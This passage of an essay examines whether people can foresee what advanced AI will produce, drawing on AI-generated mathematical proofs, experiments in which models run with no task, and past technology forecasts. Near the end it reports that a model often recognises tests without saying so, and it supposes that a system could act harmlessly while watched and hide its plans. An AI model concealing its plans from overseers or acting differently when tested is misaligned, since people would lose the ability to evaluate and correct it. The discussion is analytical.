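Specialists were much further off about multiplication. The school method for multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. People assumed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a better one in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. The student, Anatoly Karatsuba, cut each number in half. Multiplying 10^*k* *a* + *b* by 10^*k* *c* + *d* seems to take four smaller products: *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. But only the sum of the middle two matters, and

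*ad* + *bc* = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*,

so three products are enough. Using the same trick on the halves, and then on their halves, brings the total down to about *n*^1.585.

By 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-digit integers to *n* log *n*, and most specialists thought that nobody could do better. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the new bound "utterly ridiculous". He pointed out that most of the other results in OpenAI's release were at least statements that people had thought were true, unlike this one. After studying the algorithm, he found the bound plausible and congratulated the model on its brilliant ideas.

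People had held the old belief partly because the formula was tidy. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes a similar case, the problem of finding a short route through many towns. In 1976, two researchers independently found a fast method whose route is never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Some experts thought that 1.5 was the limit and tried to prove it. In 2020, a team lowered the figure by 1/10^36. Nobody thinks the new figure is the limit, and one member of the team guesses that the true limit is 4/3, which is also a tidy number.

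Computers use the fast Fourier transform to break a signal into its frequencies, for example in mobile phones and MRI scanners. Since 1965, this had taken about *n* log *n* steps for *n* samples. OpenAI's October release also improved on this slightly, and in November the company published a result that settles how few steps are possible in the standard theoretical model, where each step multiplies two earlier values by constants and adds them. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the minimum is *n* times the square root of log *n*, apart from tiny extra factors. For a million samples, log *n* is about 20, so the new formula gives about 4.5 million steps and the old one 20 million. Constant factors, which neither formula includes, can matter more than this difference in practice. Maier says it had long been an open question whether the full logarithm was needed,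 so experts had less to be wrong about here.

Some results surprised experts by the size of the improvement. The number of arithmetic steps needed to multiply two *n* by *n* grids of numbers grows as a power of *n*, and researchers have been trying to lower that power since 1969. Between 1990 and 2024, they lowered it from about 2.376 to 2.3713. An AI-based program at Google DeepMind lowered it slightly further in August 2026, and that record lasted about two months. OpenAI's figure is 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement roughly 25 times as large as that of the previous 34 years.

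### Corners that are too far apart

Linear programming means finding the best plan within a set of limits, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with limited steel and labour. The permitted plans form a many-sided solid, usually in far more than three dimensions, with a best plan at one of its corners. The standard way to find it, the simplex method, moves from corner to corner along the edges. In its traditional form, the method can always be fast only if there is always a short path along the edges to a best corner.

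In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether *n* − *d* edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other on a solid with *n* faces in *d* dimensions. A cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a solid that needs about 5% more edges than Hirsch's limit. The question then became whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*, is always enough. In November 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that no such polynomial exists.

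Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some experts expected the conjecture to be true and others expected it to be false, but most would not have bet either way. Gil Kalai had organised an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it, without success. Kalai writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026) that he was especially happy to see it refuted.

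The solids that refute it have so many dimensions that people can learn about them only by reasoning, never by examining one. According to an answer Huiberts got from an AI system, the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Writing that number out at one digit a second would take more than twenty times the age of the universe.

The Jacobian conjecture held that one can always reverse a polynomial formula that moves the points of space around and changes every small volume by the same factor. The counterexample, which Alpöge posted on social media, doubles every small volume and turns it into its mirror image, but it also sends several different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* points out that the formula fits into a single post, which made it easy for other mathematicians to check. In 2017, someone wrote on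 a mathematics forum that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down such a formula.

### Reading the proofs

OpenAI's release of 6 October contained papers on 372 problems. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had so far understood almost none of the proofs. One of the papers proved the unique games conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career and never doubted that the conjecture was true. She could not read the paper without help from an AI model, which pieced together claims from different parts of it. The proof relies on a kind of recursive construction that she had not seen before and described as "some alien craziness". She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, and she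 expects to learn a lot from this one.

Readers find it hard to tell at first whether a proof is deep or just badly written. Buckmaster said that the first AI-generated proof Alpöge sent him was "the most horrendous" he had ever read, and the two had planned to write a more elegant version. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton reported that the quality of OpenAI's papers varied wildly, and he expected mathematicians to need months to check and digest them.

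Mathematicians have already made some progress in understanding these results. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had written *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Harvey worked through the multiplication algorithm with the help of long discussions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Kalai, Jesus De Loera is planning an online seminar on the linear programming results.

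The best evidence so far that mathematicians can understand an AI system's discovery comes from an earlier result. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that square grids were close to the best arrangement, until an OpenAI model found a better family of arrangements. OpenAI says that a group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, reports that the model's arrangement had about *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε was around 10^−38, and that the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised this to about *n*^1.014. Sawin could not have improved the construction that much without seeing which parts of it mattered.

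Some mathematicians recognised their own ideas in AI solutions. Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, and he had recently used it in a paper with Sabine Braun. The model had apparently combined familiar material in a way that Sauer had not thought of. People should find such a combination easier to learn than an idea with no human source.

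Mathematicians can also come to believe a theorem without understanding why it is true. Many of the new proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Huiberts accepts the result on the Hirsch conjecture because of its Lean certificate, although she has not looked at the proof. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis Alpöge produced in November with internal Claude models consists of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. At one line every ten seconds, ten hours a day, a person would need about 13 years to read the code. People can trust the proof without reading all of it, but they do have to check that the statement the computer verified really is the Riemann hypothesis.

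A certificate like this would also be useful with a superintelligence. If the system could prove that a bridge design would hold a stated load, people could rely on the proof without understanding the design. They would still need to understand what had been proved and agree that it covered everything they cared about.

### Expected answers and unexpected proofs

Mathematicians often predicted the answers correctly. Aaronson writes that nobody seriously doubted one of the October results, that a computer with very little memory gains nothing essential from tossing coins. But another result, on a question about quantum computers that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most experts expected. Xiaolei Wu, who looked through the group theory problems, was not surprised that one famous conjecture was false but wondered how the model had disproved it.

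A guess at a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, so correctly predicting the answer to one conjecture is not very impressive. Predicting a proof is much harder, and no one seems to have predicted the code in the unique games proof. The mathematicians were like a chess spectator who knows who will win but not how, except that they were sometimes wrong about the result too.

In August 2026, Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then were solved by counterexamples. If that had continued, it would have suggested that AI systems do a particular kind of mathematics. A machine that can try a huge number of constructions might find exceptions that people miss, without being better than people at explaining why something is always true.

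Later results do not fit this pattern. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%. In December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most solved in any earlier year was four. AI systems did not rely more on counterexamples than people had. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

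The share of counterexamples is a crude measure of what kind of mathematics someone does, partly because the term is hard to define. Gowers gives the example of Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Nobody calls it a counterexample to the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are exceptions, though one could, because almost all the work is in proving something about every large odd number. The Jacobian formula and the solids with 10^(10^19) dimensions are both counterexamples but have very little else in common.

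The failures might be more informative than the successes. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 major problems, so it failed to make enough progress on roughly 3,600 of them. If those problems turned out to need a kind of idea that people are better at finding, they would reveal a difference between AI and human mathematics that the successes could not show.

The results may also have been surprising partly because few people were looking for easy solutions to these problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects AI models to keep finding easy solutions to such problems.

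### Guessing what a model will get right

Wu had often asked ChatGPT, without success, about one of the problems solved in October. He later concluded that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing time. Anyone who uses these systems similarly has to guess their abilities from the answers he or she has seen.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 kinds of task, of people who saw a model get something right or wrong and judged where else it might succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, so a computer program could predict their judgements, but the models' actual abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes mattered a lot, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions that people chose to give it.

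Suppose that a weak model fails so often that people trust it with only 20 tasks, and it gets 19 right. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it 80 tasks, and it gets 70 right. If a correct answer is worth £1 and a mistake costs £10, the weak model earns them £9 and the stronger one loses them £30. This happens because people are worse at telling when to trust the stronger model, even though it is better at almost everything.

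In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that models made more mistakes on questions that humans found harder, as people would expect. But even the largest models made some mistakes on easy questions, so users could not find a level of difficulty below which they could trust every answer. Newer models also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where older ones had avoided the question.

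People can misjudge a system even after working with it. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks and were allowed to use AI tools on a random selection of them. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they still thought the tools had made them about 20% faster.

The models in all these experiments are now out of date, and we can learn little from their particular errors about the systems of late 2026. But people cannot assume that a machine finds the same things easy as they do. We can safely assume that a person who proves a hard theorem can also do long division, yet a few years ago, AI systems that wrote fluent essays often got long multiplication wrong. A superintelligence would by definition outperform people at nearly everything, so it would rarely make such mistakes.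 It might be just as hard, though, to predict which of its abilities would most exceed ours as it was to predict the mistakes of these earlier systems.

### Problems that people had posed

In all these cases, people chose the goal. AlphaGo's makers trained it to win, Adhikari's team told its program to increase sensitivity, and OpenAI gave its model a list of problems. Knowing the goal made the result much easier to predict. This evidence therefore bears on how well people can predict the means a capable system will use, and whether they can understand them. It is almost no help in predicting what such a system would want to make.

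The systems may also fall far short of a superintelligence. AlphaGo could only play Go, and the programs that designed detectors and chips could only search for designs. The mathematical models are much closer to the machine that Good described, and Harvey thinks they already solve hard problems far better than any human. But Nicholas Williams, another mathematician whose reaction Proofs and Prompts collected, points out that mathematicians also work out which conjectures are worth making. Nobody knows whether people could still follow the work of a mind far beyond these models.

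These cases are also unusually easy for people to judge, because a game has a winner, a detector has a measurable sensitivity, and a computer can check a proof. The proof of the unique games conjecture looked alien, but Moshkovitz knew exactly what it was supposed to prove, because Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture in 2002. If a machine set its own problems, people might have to work out its goal before they could tell whether it had succeeded.

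## Present AI systems with no task set: what they make

Researchers have also run AI systems without giving them a problem to solve. What a system makes then depends more on its own tendencies, but not entirely, because someone still has to start it, write its first instruction and choose its tools.

### Two copies of Claude

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. In one test, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them an instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji, or blank space that stood for silence. Across 200 conversations,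 the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning that conversations kept settling into it from different starting points. The company had not expected it or intentionally trained the model to do it. Even in automated tests that gave the model a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached this state within 50 turns.

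When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the mystical part. The later stages may therefore show what the copies wrote when they had nothing left to say but still had to reply, rather than what they would choose to write.

Nobody has established the cause. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises one explanation, which is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the warmth would double in about seven replies and be about 17 times as great after thirty. This would explain why the conversations became so extreme, but not why they turned to mysticism. Another explanation is that companies train their models to play a helpful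 assistant, and without a human partner, a model may drift towards whichever version of that character its training reinforced most.

### Later models

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a similar test on several generations of Claude, with 200 conversations for each model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of the conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% of those between copies of two later models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Conversations between copies of Opus 4.1 still ended in spiritual bliss 32% of the time, but that ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Copies of Opus 4.6 mostly ended by exchanging single emoji. Copies of Mythos Preview talked most often about their uncertainty over their own experience, and 55% of their conversations ended in circular discussion of why they couldn't stop talking.

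A forecast of the newer models based on the 2025 results would have been wrong, and Anthropic reports the change without explaining it. The tables of contents in Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no test of this kind.

Anthropic also tried sending Mythos Preview nothing but the word "hi", over and over. The model wrote puzzled replies for about seven turns and then began making up entertainment, often a story that ran for dozens of turns. In one story, eleven animals from the land of Hi-topia set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. The stories often reached a climax at a round number of messages, and many touched on loneliness. In less systematic trials, Opus 4 had replied to the same messages with a fun fact about each number, and Opus 4.6 with musical parodies.

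Researchers can also study what a model tends towards by offering it pairs of tasks and letting it pick one. Opus 4 preferred tasks such as "Do anything you like" to more specific ones, and strongly avoided harmful tasks. Its favourites included designing a cheap water filter and inventing a whimsical deep-sea creature. Mythos 5 favoured creative and storytelling tasks more than Opus 4.8 did. But people wrote all the options, so these tests can show only which human suggestions a model favours.

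Ko and Geiping looked for similar patterns in models from several companies. They had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, and subtracted the average for that topic. The debates all started in much the same region, but each model's debates ended in a region of its own. This also happened when the researchers told the copies to discuss the topic without taking sides. Someone who had watched a model debate several topics could therefore predict something about the style of its last reply on a new one. When two different models debated, each drifted towards the other's usual region, but some drifted more than others. Claude Haiku had a strong effect on its partners' replies, while GPT-4.1 nano's replies shifted easily.

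### Eighteen runs alone

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied single agents, language models that run in a loop and can use tools. Szeider told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted. Each agent worked for ten cycles and left itself a note at the end of each one. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Szeider ran each of six models, from four companies, three times.

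Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects. In one, an agent running OpenAI's o3 chose to study ant colonies. It invented a route-finding method in which ants also leave a chemical that warns others away, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it reasoned through the code step by step and found four bugs.

In seven other runs, the agent ended up philosophizing about its own nature. One agent running Claude Opus 4.1 began with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew replaces every plank. Near the end, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent concluded that their conversation might mean more because it was finite.

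In the remaining four runs, agents experimented on themselves. An agent running Google's Gemini predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending the operator a message about predictability, but it started by rereading its description of itself. It then tried predicting only the general kind of action it would take, much as human forecasters do when they cannot predict a chess program's moves.

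OpenAI's two models produced projects in all six of their runs, and Opus produced philosophy in all three of its runs. If each run had fallen into one of the three patterns at random, there would be only about a 2% chance that three or more of the six models would show the same pattern in every run. The evidence is weaker than that, because Szeider identified the patterns from the same runs and used settings that keep random variation low. Even with those settings, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced one run of each kind.

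No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. Based on instrumental convergence, we would expect agents with long-term goals to do both. This is evidence that these agents had no such goals, but it is slight because they had only ten cycles and almost no power to change anything. The instructions, which described each agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and ended with "Enjoy!", may also have influenced them.

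### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, is weak evidence of what AI systems make with no task set, because each agent had a human owner who could tell it what to post. The site opened on 28 January 2026, and within days agents appeared to have founded a religion about crustaceans, called Crustafarianism, and written manifestos against humanity. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists reported that a security hole let people post as any agent.

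In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate what the agents did by themselves from what their owners prompted. The software behind most agents woke them on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured how uneven each agent's intervals were by dividing their standard deviation by their average. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours has the same average but scores about 1.4.

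Li counted scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, 55% scored above 1, and the rest were ambiguous.

Li then found the first posts on six topics that had made the site famous. None of the topics began with a clearly autonomous agent. The earliest posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism came from agents that posted at irregular intervals. Many agents wrote fondly about "my human", but the site's instructions had suggested that phrase.

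Irregular posting times are imperfect evidence of human influence, since an agent's posts also become irregular when its owner switches off the computer at night. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. But Li writes in one place that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the agents with regular posting times did, so the check is hard to interpret. The claim that people started the religion is therefore plausible but unproven.

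The more regular agents posted on a range of technical, philosophical and social subjects. Their owners could also direct them by writing the file that described each agent's personality. Their audience influenced them too. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents over a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their stated personalities. Moltbook is therefore much weaker evidence of what agents do without a task than Szeider's small experiment is.

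### Time is a river

Free choices would be easiest to predict if every model made the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' choices are, using 100 open-ended requests based on what real users had asked. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

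In its best-known example, the team asked AI systems for a metaphor about time. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity scores are less striking than they look. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they will be somewhat alike even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

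The river metaphor still appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of the 2,150 older answers that Jiang's team shared with them. The lack of a human comparison matters for judging whether AI makes writing more uniform, but much less for prediction. People have long compared time to a river, so someone who knew only that the models had learned from human writing could have guessed "river" and been right at least four times in five.

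That person would have done worse on most other subjects, because the answers about time were some of the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Changing the instructions also made the answers more varied. Even on time, about 16% of the newer answers included a comparison to a pickpocket, which few people would have guessed.

### Familiar material and unforeseen patterns

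Present systems may be recombining what people have written, which would make their free choices familiar and fairly predictable. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for what the agents did. Unlike the unique games proof, the Sanskrit, the replaced planks and the ants gave readers no trouble. But human writing also includes cookery and tax law. Drawing on human writing doesn't explain why copies of Opus 4 moved towards mysticism and copies of Opus 4.6 towards a single emoji, when both presumably learned from much of the same text.

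The other reading is that training leaves tendencies that designers did not choose and could not foresee. Anthropic's surprise supports this, although users had already posted examples of the bliss state in other Claude models. Such tendencies can still be easy to predict once people have seen them. After reading ten conversations between copies of Opus 4, almost anyone could have predicted how an eleventh would go. But this knowledge applied to one model and its close relatives, and a superintelligence would be a new model.

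The first reading may not extend to a far more capable system, which might learn much less from people. If a superintelligence gained most of its abilities through practice, as AlphaZero did, human writing might influence how it talked to us and little else. The second reading gives a reason to expect unintended tendencies in a superintelligence, but no way to tell what they would be or whether they would affect what it built. Among the Claude models, such tendencies changed from one generation to the next without any obvious direction.

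It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would want to make anything. Anthropic found that pairs of Claude models sometimes invented a small task but dropped it within a few turns. This fits the view that such systems have no final goals. But Szeider's o3 agent kept to its ant project for most of its run, perhaps because it had notes to refer to. Better memory alone might be enough to keep a system working for a long time on a project it would otherwise drop.

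A more capable system might also behave differently because it knew people were watching. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 often recognises when it is being tested and does not always mention it. A system with plans that people would object to could write harmless stories during the test and keep the plans to itself. The systems in these experiments could do little except write, so even a sincere one could not show what it would do with a laboratory or a factory.

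## The record of forecasts: how well people have foreseen technology and AI

People have long tried to predict what other people's laboratories and factories would produce. This should be far easier than predicting what a superintelligence would make, because the forecasters were about as intelligent as the inventors, had much the same needs, and could read the inventors' papers.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

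A fair sample of old forecasts is hard to find because people mostly remember the forecasters who got something important right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, avoided this bias by picking people who were famous for something else. He asked the company Arb Research to score the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb scored only the predictions they made in nonfiction and interviews, and excluded their stories because those had made them famous.

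Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions that involved technology. Graders marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from one, for something people already generally knew, to five, for something no existing trend pointed to. Karnofsky then looked at the predictions that reached at least 30 years ahead. The table counts a prediction as difficult if it scored four or five, and includes ambiguous cases only in the second column of figures.

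| | All predictions | All, with ambiguous cases counted as wrong | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 23 of 66 (35%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 129 of 325 (40%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 19 of 67 (28%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to float a foot or two in the air. He thought a three-dimensional television showing ballet would be a popular exhibit at the 2014 World's Fair, but that fair never took place. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location, but he also expected robot explorers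 all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold, and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad, and Clarke's somewhere in between. Getting about half right is more impressive here than on a set of yes-or-no questions, because the forecasters had to come up with the possibilities themselves, such as reading books on a telephone.

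A forecaster can also score well by choosing safe subjects. The economist Bryan Caplan won all of his first 23 public bets, mostly by betting that something dramatic would not happen. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction to allow for this, but its graders already knew the outcomes, and a prediction that came true tends to look more obvious.

### Stricter grading

Some old forecasts are so loosely worded that graders can't agree on their meaning. In 1949, Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. Arb's grader took this as a forecast of commercial flights and marked it wrong. Heinlein's line could also mean that the technology would be ready as soon as somebody paid for it, which is much harder to refute.

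Professional futurists do very badly under strict grading, which leaves out predictions too vague to test and counts the rest as right only if they came true as written. Among the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list, Patrick Dixon, who advises businesses on trends, scores about 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's score is four out of 59, based on a separate Wikipedia list of his predictions. His business partner Peter Diamandis had cited that same list to support a score of 86%.

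Volunteers have also graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky reports that they found about as many true as false among the predictions for 2009, but almost three times as many false as true among those for 2019.

The gap between Clarke's 47% and Kurzweil's 7% is therefore partly due to grading, but it also comes from what they predicted. Kurzweil put dates on dramatic changes. In 2001, for example, he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. His correct predictions were mostly less dramatic, such as the widespread use of cochlear implants.

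Knowing a subject in detail seems to help people forecast it. In the mid-1990s, executives at Microsoft wrote memos predicting that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was. They knew how the technology worked and what their competitors were doing. But in 2007 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, who presumably had equally good information, said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant market share.

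Forecasters can also be wrong about how much they know. About 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, were right. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as being 90% to 95% confident in their forecasts, which would make them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky thinks overconfident forecasters can still be useful. A weather forecaster is overconfident if it rains on only 45% of the days when she says she is sure it will, but her forecasts are still worth having if it rains on only 10% of the other days.

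### From Dartmouth to Omohundro

Forecasts of when AI will match humans have been especially poor. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that the predicted dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging, and that experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts.

Armstrong and colleagues also studied five famous predictions. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field of AI its name, thought a small group of scientists could make significant progress in one summer on getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, argued that the field's methods would soon run into trouble. Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable observer at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group, but that the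 group turned out to be wildly wrong and Dreyfus very prescient.

Since that 2014 assessment, machines have learned to do much of what the Dartmouth group hoped for and some of what Dreyfus thought was out of reach. The Dartmouth group now seems to have foreseen the field's direction but expected results some sixty years too early. Dreyfus was right about the methods of his day but less accurate about what later methods could do.

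Armstrong and colleagues rate Kurzweil's predictions as surprisingly good, but found his own assessment of them very inaccurate. They think Omohundro's argument for instrumental convergence works much better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. Gallow's and Tarsney's later results support roughly the same conclusion.

They trust models more than expert judgement, and suggest testing a model that extends a past pattern by asking whether the pattern would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. For example, Hanson used the timing of earlier economic revolutions, such as farming and industry, to estimate when the next great one would come, possibly through AI. If Europe had had little coal, industry might have started later, and the same method would give a different date for AI even if AI were no harder to build. Moore's law passes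 the test more easily, because it is hard to think of a small change in history that would have broken it.

### The mathematics olympiad

Recent forecasters have stated probabilities and precise conditions, so their forecasts are easier to grade. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

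AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated AI on three standard tests, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The superforecasters had put the chances of the results AI achieved on these tests at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

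One event happening despite a 2.3% forecast could be bad luck, since about one in 43 such events should happen. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four occurring. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving overall, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to be removing hundreds of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, but the real figure was about 10,000. So simply assuming that technology arrives sooner than people think would not have corrected their forecasts.

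Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. These simple methods did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

Forecasters who were accurate on short-term questions held much the same range of views about the risks humanity will face by 2100 as those who were inaccurate. Short-term accuracy therefore did not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

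### A million-dollar problem

Philip Tetlock, who had earlier found that experts' forecasts about politics were little better than chance five years ahead, now helps run a panel that makes monthly forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who come from industry, universities and policy organisations. In August and September 2025, weeks after the olympiad result, the panel considered the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000, offering a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one of them by then.

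In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would solve another Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

The estimates for 2027 and 2030 are better than they may seem, because the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the one earlier case, the institute took seven years. The September 2026 proof therefore cannot count by the end of 2027 and might not count by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2027 only a 2% chance because of these rules. He gave 2030 a 40% chance and 2040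 an 80% chance.

The rules explain much less of the experts' figure for 2040. A proof published in 2037 could still have counted, yet the median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not meet the conditions by 2040. In their written reasons, many panel members also doubted that AI could do the mathematics. One thought current systems could apply known techniques but not do creative work of this kind. Another quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying "anything serious" about any of the problems.

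Some members based low estimates on history. At a rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of another within five years is a little under one in five, whoever finds it. But that rate came from a period when humans did nearly all the work.

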